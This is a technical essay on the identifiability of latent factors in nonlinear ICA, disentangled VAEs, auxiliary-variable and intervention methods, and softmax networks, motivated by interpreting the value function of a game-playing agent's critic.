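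We transform each remaining variable in the same way, holding fixed all the variables already treated. Because $y_1$ is a percentile rank, it is uniform between 0 and 1. $y_2$ is also uniform between 0 and 1 within every group of cases that share a value of $x_1$. Knowing $y_1$ therefore doesn't help predict $y_2$, so the two are independent.

For height and weight, for example, the recipe gives each person a height percentile and a weight percentile among people of the same height. If we start with weight instead, it gives a weight percentile and a height percentile among people of the same weight. Suppose both measurements follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.8 (chosen to keep the arithmetic simple). A person of average weight who is one standard deviation taller than average gets the coordinates (0.84, 0.09) if height comes first, and (0.50, 0.95) if weight comes first.

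In each pair, the two coordinates are independent and uniform across the population. Each coordinate in one pair depends on both coordinates in the other. The data can't show which pair, if either, contains the real factors behind human bodies.

The solution depends on more than the order of the variables. Hyvärinen and colleagues observe in the textbook that applying a linear transformation to the data before using the recipe generally gives yet another solution. The 2023 review by Hyvärinen and colleagues makes the same point about nonlinear transformations and traces the basic construction back to Darmois in 1952. Body-mass index could therefore be the first component, as could almost any other smooth function of height and weight. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls it absurd that any observed variable could count as an independent component when independence is the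 only criterion.

For a critic, we could even start with its own estimate $V$. The first coordinate is then the percentile rank of $V$, the others are independent of it, and $V$ depends only on the first coordinate. So requiring the coordinates to be statistically independent doesn't rule out what we did in the last section, where we used $V$ as a coordinate to get a value function with a single term.

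Non-Gaussian sources don't help either. Once we have independent coordinates, we can stretch each one separately until its distribution matches that of a true source. The false coordinates then have the same joint distribution as the true sources. A better algorithm wouldn't help, because, as Hyvärinen and colleagues stress, identifiability is a property of the probabilistic model and not of the method used to fit it.

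Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. In the textbook, Hyvärinen and colleagues report an argument by Lin based on the fact that a smooth mixture is approximately linear near any point. If the whole mixture is linear, the same matrix $A$ applies everywhere, and the Hessians of the log density at two points are enough to determine $A$. If the mixture is nonlinear, the matrix changes from point to point, and $n(n-1)/2$ degrees of freedom remain at each point. Two sources leave one degree of freedom, an angle of rotation, and ten sources leave 45.

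The textbook therefore distinguishes finding independent components, which is always possible, from finding the sources that actually produced the data, which requires prior knowledge about the sources or the mixture. The two tasks coincide in the linear case.

### The impossibility theorem for disentanglement

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, brought this result to the machine-learning researchers who were trying to learn disentangled representations. Their Theorem 1 is as follows. Let $d > 1$, and let $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$ have any distribution $P$ with a density that factorises, $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. Then there are infinitely many bijective functions $f$ from the support of $z$ to itself with these two properties:

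$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \ \text{ almost everywhere, for all } i \text{ and } j,$$

$$P(z \le u) = P(f(z) \le u) \ \text{ for all } u \text{ in the support.}$$

The support is the set of values that $z$ can take, and "almost everywhere" allows exceptions with no volume, such as isolated points. The first property means that every new coordinate responds to every old one, which Locatello and colleagues call complete entanglement. The second means that the new coordinates have the same distribution as the old ones.

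The proof constructs $f$ in four steps.

1. Replace each factor by its percentile rank, $g_i(z_i) = P(Z_i \le z_i)$, where $Z_i$ is the random factor and $z_i$ a particular value of it. Because the factors are independent, the results are independent and uniform.
2. Turn each uniform variable into a standard Gaussian one by applying $h_i = \psi^{-1}$, where $\psi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. The cloud of points is now perfectly round.
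3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix $A$, that is, a rotation or reflection, that has no zero entries. The cloud doesn't change, but every coordinate is now a blend of all the others.
4. Undo the second step and then the first, so that each coordinate has its original distribution again.

Altogether,

$$f = g^{-1} \circ h^{-1} \circ A \circ h \circ g.$$

Since $g$ and $h$ treat each coordinate separately, the chain rule gives $\partial f_i/\partial u_j$ as the matrix entry $A_{ij}$ multiplied and divided by nonzero slopes. No entry of $A$ is zero, so none of these derivatives is zero. Locatello and colleagues get infinitely many such matrices from reflections of the form $A = I - 2vv^\top$, where $v$ is a unit vector with $v_1 = \sqrt{\alpha}$, for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 0.5, and all its other entries equal.

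The height and weight example was already a case of this. The function that leads from the height-first coordinates to the weight-first coordinates is exactly $f$ with

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & -0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

### The same data with and without an additive value function

We can apply the same $f$ to the coin critic, $V = 5 + 3z_1 + 2z_2$. Suppose the coin's and the wall's visibility are independent and uniform between 0 and 1 in a new set of levels. If the coin's visibility rises from 0.5 to 0.84 while the wall's stays at 0.5, both of the new coordinates $y = f(z)$ change, from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.79, 0.73).

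To see whether $V$ is additive in $y$, take the four corners at which $y_1$ and $y_2$ are each 0.5 or 0.84. The critic's estimates are 7.50 with both low, 8.82 with only $y_1$ high, 7.60 with only $y_2$ high and 8.60 with both high. The four-corner test gives

$$8.60 - 8.82 - 7.60 + 7.50 = -0.32,$$

so $V$ is not additive in the new coordinates. An observer who takes $z$ for the true factors would report two separate values, and one who takes $y$ would report an interaction between them. Both sets of coordinates have the same distribution, and with a suitable rendering function each produces the same pictures equally often.

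If the factors are Gaussian with equal spread, $f$ is the matrix $A$ and $V$ remains additive, but its weights change from 3 and 2 to 3.6 and 0.2. A coin agent that had two substantial values now appears to care about almost nothing but $y_1$, again without any change in the data.

An unsupervised algorithm receives the same pictures in two possible worlds. One world draws $z$ and renders a picture from it. The other draws $y$, converts it to $z$ with $f^{-1}$, and then renders the picture in the same way. The algorithm therefore learns the same representation in both worlds, and that representation must be entangled with the factors of at least one of them. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) add in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this is true even with infinite data.

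The theorem covers only independent factors, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. It also covers every conceivable world, including those with very contrived rendering functions. Real data may have more structure, and a learning method may be more likely to find some solutions than others. Such tendencies are called inductive biases. Locatello and colleagues conclude that disentanglement needs both a method biased towards a particular kind of solution and data for which solutions of that kind are the true ones.

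A preference for simplicity is one natural candidate, since rendering a picture from $y$ requires undoing $f$ first. With uniform factors, undoing $f$ takes several nonlinear operations, so a preference for simple rendering functions might well rule out $y$. With Gaussian factors, undoing $f$ takes a single matrix multiplication, which a neural network can absorb into its first layer without adding any computation.

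### What happened when people tried

In 2019, most methods for unsupervised disentanglement were versions of the variational autoencoder, or VAE. In a VAE, an encoder turns a picture into a short list of numbers, its latent coordinates, and a decoder rebuilds the picture from them. The encoder gives a mean and a variance for each coordinate, and the decoder receives the mean plus random noise of that variance. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises coordinates whose distribution differs from a standard Gaussian. The disentanglement methods strengthen this penalty or add another, usually to make the coordinates more independent.

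Locatello and colleagues compared six of these methods: β-VAE, AnnealedVAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and two versions of DIP-VAE. They trained each one on seven data sets, using six strengths of its penalty and 50 random seeds. (A seed is the number that determines the random choices in a training run, such as the initial weights.) This produced $6 \times 6 \times 50 \times 7 = 12{,}600$ models, all with the same architecture and ten latent coordinates. The data sets were artificial or tightly controlled, so the true factors were known. They included dSprites, a standard collection of simple shapes, and a variant that places the shapes on patches of Munch's *The Scream*.

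They scored the models with six metrics of disentanglement. The Mutual Information Gap, for example, compares the two coordinates that carry the most information about a given factor. A large gap between them means that a single coordinate represents the factor. Five of the six metrics tended to agree, though only mildly on some data sets.

The choice of method mattered less than the random seed and the penalty strength together. On average, the method alone explained 37% of the variance in the scores. The method and the penalty strength together explained 59%, and Locatello and colleagues attribute the rest to the random seed. A run with a good seed and a poor penalty strength often scored higher than one with a bad seed and a good penalty strength.

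Runs with the same data, architecture, method and penalty strength differed in quality by more than reordering and rescaling the coordinates could explain. The training data therefore didn't determine the representation, even up to those changes. If the runs had scored equally, they still might not have learned the same representation, since two representations can be equally entangled in different ways.

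Picking out any good runs with disentanglement metrics requires knowing the true factors, which an unsupervised method is supposed to find. Locatello and colleagues checked whether quantities available without labels, such as the reconstruction error or the size of the penalty, could replace the metrics. They found some correlations with the disentanglement scores but no clear pattern.

They also tried to transfer good settings from one case to another. For a random seed, metric and data set, they selected the method and penalty strength with the best score. They then trained that choice against a randomly selected model on a new seed and counted how often it did at least as well:

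| | Same data set | Different data set |
|---|---|---|
| Same metric | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different metric | 62.6% | 54.9% |

With no useful information, the figure would be about 50%. Good settings carried over well to new seeds when everything else stayed the same, but finding them requires labels for that data set. On a new data set, the advantage was small. Even with the best settings, researchers would still have to tell good seeds from bad ones.

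The penalties made the noisy codes less correlated, as intended. But researchers normally use the means, without the noise, as the representation. For most of the methods, the means became more correlated as the penalty grew. The exception was the first version of DIP-VAE, which penalises correlations between the means directly.

A longer version of the study, in which Locatello and colleagues trained over 14,000 models on eight data sets and used seven metrics, came to the same conclusions. The experiment covers only the VAEs of its time and mostly toy pictures, so it doesn't show that every unsupervised method must behave this way. In his doctoral thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), Locatello also reports that labels for only 0.01% to 0.5% of the data were enough to train disentangled models and to recognise them.

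To know that a training run has produced good coordinates, someone who hopes to read a list of values off a critic needs examples in which the factors are already labelled. So they need at least part of the list before they start.

### Why variational autoencoders sometimes find meaningful axes

Still, some of the runs were good, and VAEs do better at this than one might expect from the theory. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) set out to explain why in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*. In its ideal form, the VAE's training objective doesn't change if we rotate the latent space, because the encoder can apply a rotation $U$ and the decoder can undo it. Optimising this ideal objective therefore wouldn't favour one set of axes over another.

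But in the VAEs that people actually build, the encoder gives each coordinate its own variance and leaves out correlations to make computation easier. The noise is therefore always aligned with the axes, and Rolínek and colleagues show that this breaks the symmetry.

Their example is a decoder that turns two latent numbers into three outputs:

$$(x, y) \mapsto (4x + y,\ -3x + y,\ 5x - y).$$

If the noise in $x$ has variance $\sigma_x^2$ and the noise in $y$ has variance $\sigma_y^2$, the expected squared error of the output is

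$$(4^2 + 3^2 + 5^2)\,\sigma_x^2 + (1^2 + 1^2 + 1^2)\,\sigma_y^2 = 50\sigma_x^2 + 3\sigma_y^2.$$

The VAE can't set the noise to zero, because the penalty on the code rises as the noise approaches zero. In a simplified version of the problem, the penalty fixes the product $\sigma_x^2\sigma_y^2$, say at 1. The error is then smallest when $x$ gets little noise and $y$ gets a lot, and its minimum is $2\sqrt{50 \cdot 3} \approx 24.5$.

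If we rotate the latent space by 45 degrees and the decoder compensates, the outputs without noise are exactly as before. With noise, the error is $30.5\sigma_x^2 + 22.5\sigma_y^2$, and its minimum is about 52.4, more than twice the minimum before the rotation. Both coordinates now strongly affect the output, so the VAE can't encode either one imprecisely without a large error. Training will therefore rotate the axes back.

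However, it won't turn them back exactly to $x$ and $y$, because the smallest error over all rotations, $2\sqrt{50 \cdot 3 - 4^2} \approx 23.2$, occurs about 5 degrees away from the original axes. At that angle, the two latent coordinates move the output in perpendicular directions. Rolínek and colleagues prove that at every optimum of their simplified objective, the decoder's responses to small changes in different coordinates are perpendicular. Principal component analysis (PCA) chooses its axes in much the same way, by finding perpendicular directions of greatest variation.

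They tested the explanation by removing the shortcut and allowing correlated noise. On dSprites, this version scored 0.12 on a disentanglement scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.33 for the β-VAE. A plain autoencoder, which has no noise, scored 0.09. On artificial data made with a linear map from two factors, the β-VAE scored 0.99 and the other two each scored 0.71.

This is good evidence that the axis-aligned noise is responsible for much of the effect. It also shows that VAE training favors coordinates that differ in how strongly they affect the picture and that affect it in perpendicular directions. If the true factors have these properties, the VAE can find them "by accident", as the title puts it. But if a coin and a wall change the picture equally strongly and in perpendicular directions, rotating their two coordinates doesn't raise the training loss, so training doesn't favor the original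 coordinates over the rotated ones.

A further problem for reading values is that the mechanism measures a factor's importance by how much it changes the pixels. A wall that fills a third of the screen counts for far more than a small coin, whatever the reward is. Such axes might describe pictures sensibly but still be a poor way to divide up what an agent wants.

### Restrictions on how factors make pictures

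Another way to escape the theorem is to assume something about the mixture. Hyvärinen and colleagues' textbook has two early examples. In a post-nonlinear mixture, the sources first mix linearly, and then each sensor distorts its own reading:

$$x_i = f_i\Big(\sum_j a_{ij}s_j\Big).$$

If sources are mixed linearly and each sensor then distorts its own signal, the sources are usually as identifiable as in the linear case, under weak conditions. This is a good model of a microphone with a faulty amplifier, but a poor one of a camera. A mixture of two sources that preserves angles also has a unique solution up to a rotation, with some further assumptions.

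A simple argument works for any number of factors if the mixture preserves small distances as well as angles, meaning that equally small steps in the space of factors change the picture by equal amounts, whatever their direction or starting point. If two sets of coordinates both have this property and describe the same pictures, the map from one to the other must also preserve small distances. On a connected region, the only smooth maps that do so are rotations, reflections and shifts. The remaining problem is linear, and Comon's theorem solves it if at most one factor is Gaussian.

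In the example with uniform factors, this assumption rules out the function $f$ because $f$ stretches some regions and squeezes others. With Gaussian factors, $f$ is only a reflection, so the assumption allows it.

The assumption is roughly right when a coin and a monster move in different parts of a plain background. Each step of the coin changes about as many pixels as the last, and the two objects affect different pixels, so their effects are perpendicular. The assumption fails when one object passes in front of the other, or when an object comes closer and looks bigger. Other work allows a general mixture but uses extra information, such as the order of the frames in a video or a label for each picture.

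### Data and networks

All these results concern what an algorithm can learn about the hidden factors from data. Theorem 1 compares two possible worlds that produce the same pictures, not two descriptions of a trained network, so it doesn't imply that a network's own axes are arbitrary.

A VAE's data may fit many sets of factors equally well, but the trained network adds noise separately along each of its own axes. If we describe its code in rotated coordinates, the noise in different coordinates generally becomes correlated, and one variance per coordinate no longer describes it. The original axes are therefore special to that network, even if an unlucky training run leaves none of them matching a recognisable factor.

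## What extra information makes latent coordinates identifiable?

Independence alone doesn't identify the hidden factors, because many different sets of coordinates can be independent under a single distribution. But suppose the coin game has several kinds of level, and the coin's visibility varies a lot in some and the wall's in others. The coordinates then have to be independent within every kind of level, and a false set that is independent in one kind may not be in another.

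Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2019), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, built a general theory on this idea. They assume that each observation $x$ comes with a second observed quantity $u$, the auxiliary variable. It can be the number of a time segment, a class label, the previous frame of a video, or the sound that goes with an image. As before, $x = f(s)$, where $f$ is any smooth invertible function of the sources $s$. The sources must be independent for each value of $u$:

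$$\log p(s \mid u) = q_1(s_1, u) + q_2(s_2, u) + \dots + q_n(s_n, u).$$

They may still be dependent overall. If fog makes both the coin and the wall harder to see, their visibilities are correlated across levels, but can be independent among levels with equally thick fog. The coin agent's original training levels don't qualify, because the coin stands next to the wall in all of them.

Hyvärinen and colleagues warn against using a $u$ that is a function of $x$, which rules out the critic's own estimate $V$. Among pictures with $V = 5 + 3z_1 + 2z_2 = 8$, $z_1$ determines $z_2$, even if the two are independent across all pictures.

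### Learning from shuffled pairs

The learning method is an ordinary classification task. One data set contains the true pairs $(x, u)$. In the other, each $x$ has a $u$ taken at random from the rest of the data. A neural network learns to tell true pairs from shuffled ones, using a score of the form

$$r(x, u) = \psi_1(h_1(x), u) + \dots + \psi_n(h_n(x), u).$$

The network computes $n$ features $h_i(x)$ and compares each one with $u$ separately. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the best score is $\log p(x \mid u) - \log p(x)$.

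To see how this helps, compare the score for some value $u$ with the score for a reference value $u_0$:

$$D_u(x) = \log p(x \mid u) - \log p(x \mid u_0) = \sum_i \left[q_i(s_i, u) - q_i(s_i, u_0)\right].$$

The mixture stretches and squeezes space in the same way for both values of $u$, so its effect cancels in $D_u$. This function is additive in the sources, and we can estimate it from the data without knowing them. An auxiliary variable with many values provides many functions that are additive in the same hidden coordinates, whereas a critic provides at most one additive function.

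### Two sources and three time segments

Take two independent Gaussian sources with mean zero whose variances change between three time segments:

| Segment | Variance of $s_1$ | Variance of $s_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |

The logarithm of such a density is $-s^2/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant. Leaving out the constants, a comparison with segment 0 gives

$$D_1 = \tfrac38 s_1^2 + \tfrac14 s_2^2, \qquad D_2 = \tfrac14 s_1^2 + \tfrac38 s_2^2.$$

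These are two linear equations for two unknowns, and their solution is

$$s_1^2 = 4.8\,D_1 - 3.2\,D_2, \qquad s_2^2 = 4.8\,D_2 - 3.2\,D_1.$$

So anyone who knew the variances could compute both squares for every observation, however contorted the mixture is.

In practice, the variances are unknown too, and we learn only that the squares are some linear combinations of $D_1$ and $D_2$. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) prove in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* that the sources are still identifiable in a case like this. To see why, let $y_1$ be a coordinate from another model of the same kind that fits all three segments, so that $y_1^2 = \alpha s_1^2 + \beta s_2^2$, up to an additive constant. The left side has zero slope in every direction along the curve $y_1 = 0$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both nonzero, the right side has zero slope only at the point $s_1 = s_2 = 0$.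 So one of them must be zero, and $y_1$ is a rescaled copy of one source, possibly with the opposite sign.

Two segments would not be enough. $D_1$ is constant along ellipses in the plane of the sources. We can move every point along its ellipse at a speed that keeps the density in segment 0 unchanged. Because $D_1$ doesn't change along the ellipse, the density in segment 1 also stays the same. The new coordinates fit both segments perfectly, but each coordinate depends on both sources.

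Three segments are also not enough to identify the coordinates if the two variances always change together, for example from (1, 1) to (4, 4) to (9, 9). Here the cloud of points is round in every segment, so rotating it doesn't change its distribution.

### How much variety is enough?

For the general case, let $y = h(x)$ be the learned coordinates and let $v$ be the map that leads from them to the true sources, so that $s = v(y)$. The best score, written once in each set of coordinates, gives

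$$\sum_i \psi_i(y_i, u) = \sum_i q_i(v_i(y), u) - \log p_s(v(y)),$$

where $p_s$ is the density of the sources over all values of $u$ together. Now take the mixed derivative with respect to two learned coordinates $y_j$ and $y_k$. The left side is additive, so it disappears, and what remains is

$$\sum_i \left[ q_i''\,\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial y_j}\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial y_k} + q_i'\,\frac{\partial^2 v_i}{\partial y_j\,\partial y_k} \right] = \text{a term without } u.$$

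The primes are derivatives with respect to the source. At any one point, this equation has $2n$ unknowns that don't depend on $u$: the $n$ products of slopes and the $n$ mixed derivatives of $v$. Each value of $u$ gives another equation in the same unknowns, and subtracting the equation for $u_0$ cancels the right side. If $2n$ of the resulting equations are linearly independent, every unknown is zero, so no source depends on two learned coordinates.

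Hyvärinen and colleagues call this condition the assumption of variability. For $n$ sources, it requires at least $2n + 1$ values of $u$ that affect the sources in sufficiently different ways. The method then recovers the sources, though their order may change and each may be distorted separately from the others.

The three time segments don't satisfy the assumption of variability, because only one number per source, its variance, changes with $u$. Hyvärinen and colleagues prove a separate theorem for such simple families. If $k$ numbers per source change, $nk + 1$ suitable values of $u$ are enough, but the theorem recovers only a linear mixture of certain functions of the sources, such as their squares. Khemakhem and colleagues show that the mixture usually reduces to a reordering. Gaussian sources are an exception when only their means change, because rotating the sources together with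 their means gives the same data in every segment, however many segments there are.

Khemakhem and colleagues built the auxiliary variable $u$ into a VAE by letting the assumed distribution of the latent coordinates depend on it. They tested the method on artificial data with five sources and 40 segments of 1,000 points each. They measured performance by the mean correlation coefficient, which matches each source with a learned coordinate and averages the strength of the correlations. The new method scored above 0.95, while three VAEs that didn't use $u$ estimated the sources poorly.

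They also built a case in which an older contrastive method fails. The network was trained to identify which segment each observation came from, and the mean of one observed variable shifted strongly between segments. The network could classify the segments accurately from that variable alone, and it never separated the sources. High accuracy on the contrastive task is therefore weak evidence that a network has found the right coordinates.

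Time series may not require a separately recorded $u$. *Self-sufficient Independent Component Analysis for Demixing Flows* (Liu, 2025) uses each signal's own values at other times as its auxiliary variable. The signals must differ enough in how they depend on their own past and future. For example, two Gaussian signals with the same dynamics after rescaling can still be rotated into each other.

### Sparse and additive mixtures

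Other results need no auxiliary variable and instead restrict the mixture. Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, assume that each source influences only some of the observed variables. Their condition, structural sparsity, is that for every source there is a set of observed variables that have this source, and no other, in common. For example, suppose

$$x_1 = f_1(s_1, s_2), \qquad x_2 = f_2(s_1, s_3), \qquad x_3 = f_3(s_2, s_3).$$

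Each observation mixes two sources, but $x_1$ and $x_2$ share only $s_1$, $x_1$ and $x_3$ share only $s_2$, and $x_2$ and $x_3$ share only $s_3$. Coordinates that blend the sources would generally need more connections to the observations. Zheng and colleagues therefore look for independent sources and a mixture with as few connections as possible. They prove that this recovers the sources, up to their order and a separate distortion of each, under some further technical conditions. The main theorem requires as many observed variables as sources.

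They also tried the method on pictures of triangles generated from four independent factors. The learned coordinates appeared to match rotation, width, height and grey level. But the condition is hard to meet for raw pixels, because a source counts as influencing a pixel if it affects that pixel anywhere in its range. Two objects that can each move across the whole screen both influence every pixel, so no set of pixels singles out either one. Zheng and colleagues give a similar example, in which microphones crowded into one corner of a safari park all pick up nearly all the animals.

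Additive decoders are a better match for pictures of separate objects. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, assume that the picture is a sum of smaller pictures, each depending on its own block of latent coordinates:

$$f(z) = \sum_B f^{(B)}(z_B).$$

Suppose the pictures show two balls that move in two dimensions, and each block contains the position of one ball. If the learned decoder has the same form and reconstructs the pictures perfectly, then under the theorem's conditions it recovers the blocks up to their order and an invertible change within each block. Each ball then has its own block, but its position may be given in any coordinates, such as horizontal and vertical position or distance and angle.

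Here the pixels take the place of the values of $u$. Each pixel is an additive function of the same hidden coordinates, so each gives an equation for the same unknown derivatives. The equations must again differ enough, a condition Lachapelle and colleagues call sufficient nonlinearity. Two sources with one coordinate each give four unknowns, so the picture needs at least four pixel values. A critic has only one output, so the theorem can't identify coordinates from an additive $V$ alone. It also doesn't apply to linear decoders, which, like linear value heads, remain additive in every linear basis.

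The factors don't have to be independent. In one experiment, Lachapelle and colleagues trained decoders on pictures of two balls that moved up and down but were never both in the upper half. The additive decoder scored 91.5 out of 100 for recovering the two heights, compared with 70.6 for an ordinary decoder. It could also generate pictures with both balls in the upper half, a combination absent from its training data.

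The factors can be dependent, but their observed combinations must still fill out regions of the latent space. A coin and a wall that always appear together only trace out a line. The model also can't represent one object passing in front of another, and Lachapelle and colleagues removed such pictures from the experiment with balls that moved in two dimensions.

*Kinks vs. Smoothness* (2026) proves identifiability without an auxiliary variable when the densities of the sources have a kink, as the sharply peaked Laplace density does, and the mixture and its inverse are real analytic. (A real analytic function equals its Taylor series near every point, so it can't have kinks.) The analyticity assumption excludes the entangling function in the impossibility theorem, because that function converts each source to its percentile rank, and this conversion isn't analytic for a Laplace source. On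 photographs of celebrities' faces, the method found several interpretable coordinates, but there is no complete list of true factors to compare them with.

### Paired views and interventions

A second recording of the same scene can also serve as $u$. Lyu and Fu (2022), in *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, describe a version in which the second view is a different mixture of slightly perturbed copies of the same sources. The classifier then has to identify which two views belong together. An example would be two cameras recording one game level, with some independent variation between their recordings.

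Interventions change the factors themselves. In simulations, *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022) obtained correlation scores close to one when each latent factor had one intervention that set it to a fixed value. For the coin agent, someone could build levels with the wall held fixed while the coin varies, and the other way round.

One intervention per factor takes a lot of work when there are many factors. *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) shows that for linear mixtures the number of interventions need only grow with the logarithm of the number of factors, if each intervention may affect several at once. For every pair of factors, one intervention must affect the first but not the second, and another must do the reverse. Six interventions can meet this condition for 20 factors, because there are exactly 20 ways to choose three of the six, so each factor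 can be affected by a different three. The analyst doesn't need to know which factors each intervention affects. The theorem also requires data collected without an intervention and a change in the noise levels that differs between factors. It recovers the factors up to order and scale.

### What the remaining ambiguity does to a value function

Many of these theorems leave the order of the coordinates and a separate distortion of each one open. For an additive value function, this is fairly harmless. Suppose the coin critic is $V = 5 + 3z_1 + 2z_2$, and the method delivers $y_1 = z_1^2$ instead of $z_1$, with $z_1$ between 0 and 1. Then

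$$V = 5 + 3\sqrt{y_1} + 2z_2.$$

The coin still has its own term, but that term is no longer linear. Its slope is 3 at $y_1 = 0.25$ and 1.5 at $y_1 = 1$, so no single number is the coin's weight. $V$ still changes by a total of 3 when the coin goes from absent to fully visible. With a reversed coordinate such as $1 - z_1$, the term would fall instead of rise, so we can't interpret its direction without knowing which end of the scale corresponds to a visible coin.

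Interactions between coordinates are also preserved. Distorting each coordinate separately turns rectangles into rectangles, so the four-corner test compares the same four situations and gives the same result. The Crafter critic whose value depends on having both a pickaxe and a diamond therefore stays non-additive. Whether $V$ is additive has a definite answer once the coordinates are identified up to these changes, but not when every smooth change of coordinates is equally good.

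A leftover linear mixture is a more serious problem because it can redistribute the weights of a linear head and usually destroys the additivity of a curved function. The coin critic would face this problem if the coin and wall factors were Gaussian with equal variances and only their means changed between levels.

Additive decoders leave less ambiguity. The learned coordinates don't mix the balls, so if $V$ is a sum of one term for each ball, it is still such a sum in the learned coordinates. But we can't tell from the theorem whether the term for a ball divides further into a height term and a width term.

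### How much data does it take?

The identifiability theorems assume unlimited data. Lyu and Fu gave the first finite-sample analysis of the shuffled-pairs method, and Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, sharpened it. Jiang's bound on the number of samples is

$$n = \Theta\!\left(\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2\,\Delta}\right).$$

Here $d$ is the number of sources, $\epsilon$ is one minus the mean correlation coefficient, and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. $\Delta$ measures how different the source distributions are for the two most similar values of $u$. $\Theta$ means the formula holds up to a constant factor. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as much data.

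Jiang's condition for identifiability, $\Delta > 0$, is weaker than the assumption of variability. The three segments with variances (1, 1), (4, 4) and (9, 9) have a $\Delta$ of about 0.26, yet we can rotate their sources freely. More data can't help there, so the bound can apply only where something else already guarantees identifiability.

In Jiang's experiments, the predicted dependence on $d$ and $\Delta$ held almost perfectly, but more data hardly reduced the error. According to the theory, the error should fall as $n^{-0.5}$, so a thousand times more data should make it about 32 times smaller. The first of 15 configurations to show any decline had an exponent of $-0.0014$, a reduction of about 1% for the same increase in data. Jiang attributes the gap to the training procedure, which doesn't find the ideal solution the theory assumes.

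Lee and colleagues also give explicit error bounds for linear mixtures with interventions. They know of only one earlier bound for such causal problems. That bound requires a separate intervention for every factor, and its error shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data.

### Do the assumptions hold outside simulations?

Usually nobody knows the true factors behind real data, so it is hard to tell whether a method has found them. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, avoided this problem by using a tunnel containing a coloured lamp, two rotating polarising filters, a camera and several light sensors. They set the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters, so they knew all five factors.

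One of the methods Gamella and colleagues tested learns from interventions on single factors. They gave it 10,000 pictures from each of six environments, one without an intervention and one for each factor. Its mean correlation coefficient was only 0.285 on the real pictures, compared with 0.891 on pictures from a noise-free simulator with the same inputs. A simple network trained with the correct answers could recover all five factors from the real pictures, so they did contain the information. Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is highly sensitive to noise in how the factors produce the pictures.

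A method that learns from several views failed to separate the two filter angles, even though one sensor reading was almost perfectly correlated with one of them. None of the three methods that Gamella and colleagues tested recovered the factors consistently, and most had trouble even with the simulated data. The experiment tests only assumptions about how factors produce observations, since the researchers chose the distribution of the factors themselves. But the system is much simpler than most in which people want to find hidden factors.

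A researcher can run some checks without knowing the factors. An auxiliary-variable model with many segments requires one set of coordinates to be independent within all of them. If the learned coordinates are dependent within some segments, either the model is wrong or the training has failed. Independence in every segment is encouraging, but the example with equal variances shows that false coordinates can also pass this test. For a video game, a researcher can check more directly by comparing the learned coordinates with the positions of the coin and the wall, which the game's program stores.

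### Identified factors are not yet values

Even a perfect method would recover the factors behind the pictures, not how much an agent values them. Suppose two agents play the same levels, one rewarded for reaching coins and the other penalised for it. Nonlinear ICA on a shared set of pictures gives the same coin and wall coordinates for both. The coordinates don't include the weight each agent gives them, which comes from that agent's critic. The coin's weight may well be positive in one critic and negative in the other.

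The factors of the world may also divide things up differently from the agent. Let $c$ be the position of a coin and $a$ the position of the agent, and suppose a method has identified both. A critic that responds only to the distance between them might compute

$$V = 10 - (c - a)^2.$$

This function isn't additive in $c$ and $a$, since its mixed derivative is 2 everywhere. Someone who described it using only the identified factors would report an interaction between them, although the critic uses a single quantity, the distance to the coin.

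## Does training on predictions or rewards fix the coordinates?

The factors behind the pictures may be the wrong coordinates for describing a critic. They are wrong, for example, for a critic that responds only to the distance to the coin. The outputs a network has learned to produce, such as labels, next words, actions or estimates of reward, provide another kind of evidence. If two networks give the same outputs for every input, how similar do their representations have to be?

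### Networks that output probabilities

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, answered this for a family of networks that includes image classifiers and language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3. A network in this family computes a representation $z(x)$ and has an output vector $g_a$ for each possible answer $a$. The dot product $g_a \cdot z(x)$ is the answer's score, or logit, and the probabilities are

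$$p(a \mid x) = \frac{e^{g_a \cdot z(x)}}{\sum_b e^{g_b \cdot z(x)}}.$$

The policy of a game-playing agent often has this form too, with one answer for each action.

Take a second network, with representation $z'$ and output vectors $g'_a$, that assigns the same probabilities for every $x$. If we subtract the log-probabilities of two answers $a$ and $b$, the denominators cancel:

$$\log p(a \mid x) - \log p(b \mid x) = (g_a - g_b) \cdot z(x) = (g'_a - g'_b) \cdot z'(x).$$

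This is one linear equation between $z$ and $z'$. If both have $n$ coordinates, we can choose $n$ pairs of answers and write the differences between their output vectors as the rows of two matrices, $G$ and $G'$. Then

$$G\,z(x) = G'\,z'(x), \qquad \text{so} \qquad z(x) = G^{-1}G'\,z'(x).$$

The matrix $G^{-1}G'$ is the same for every $x$, so the two representations differ only by an invertible linear map. The proof needs $G$ and $G'$ to be invertible, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. The differences between output vectors must point in $n$ independent directions, which requires at least $n + 1$ possible answers. Language models easily exceed this minimum, since they choose among tens of thousands of next words and have far fewer coordinates.

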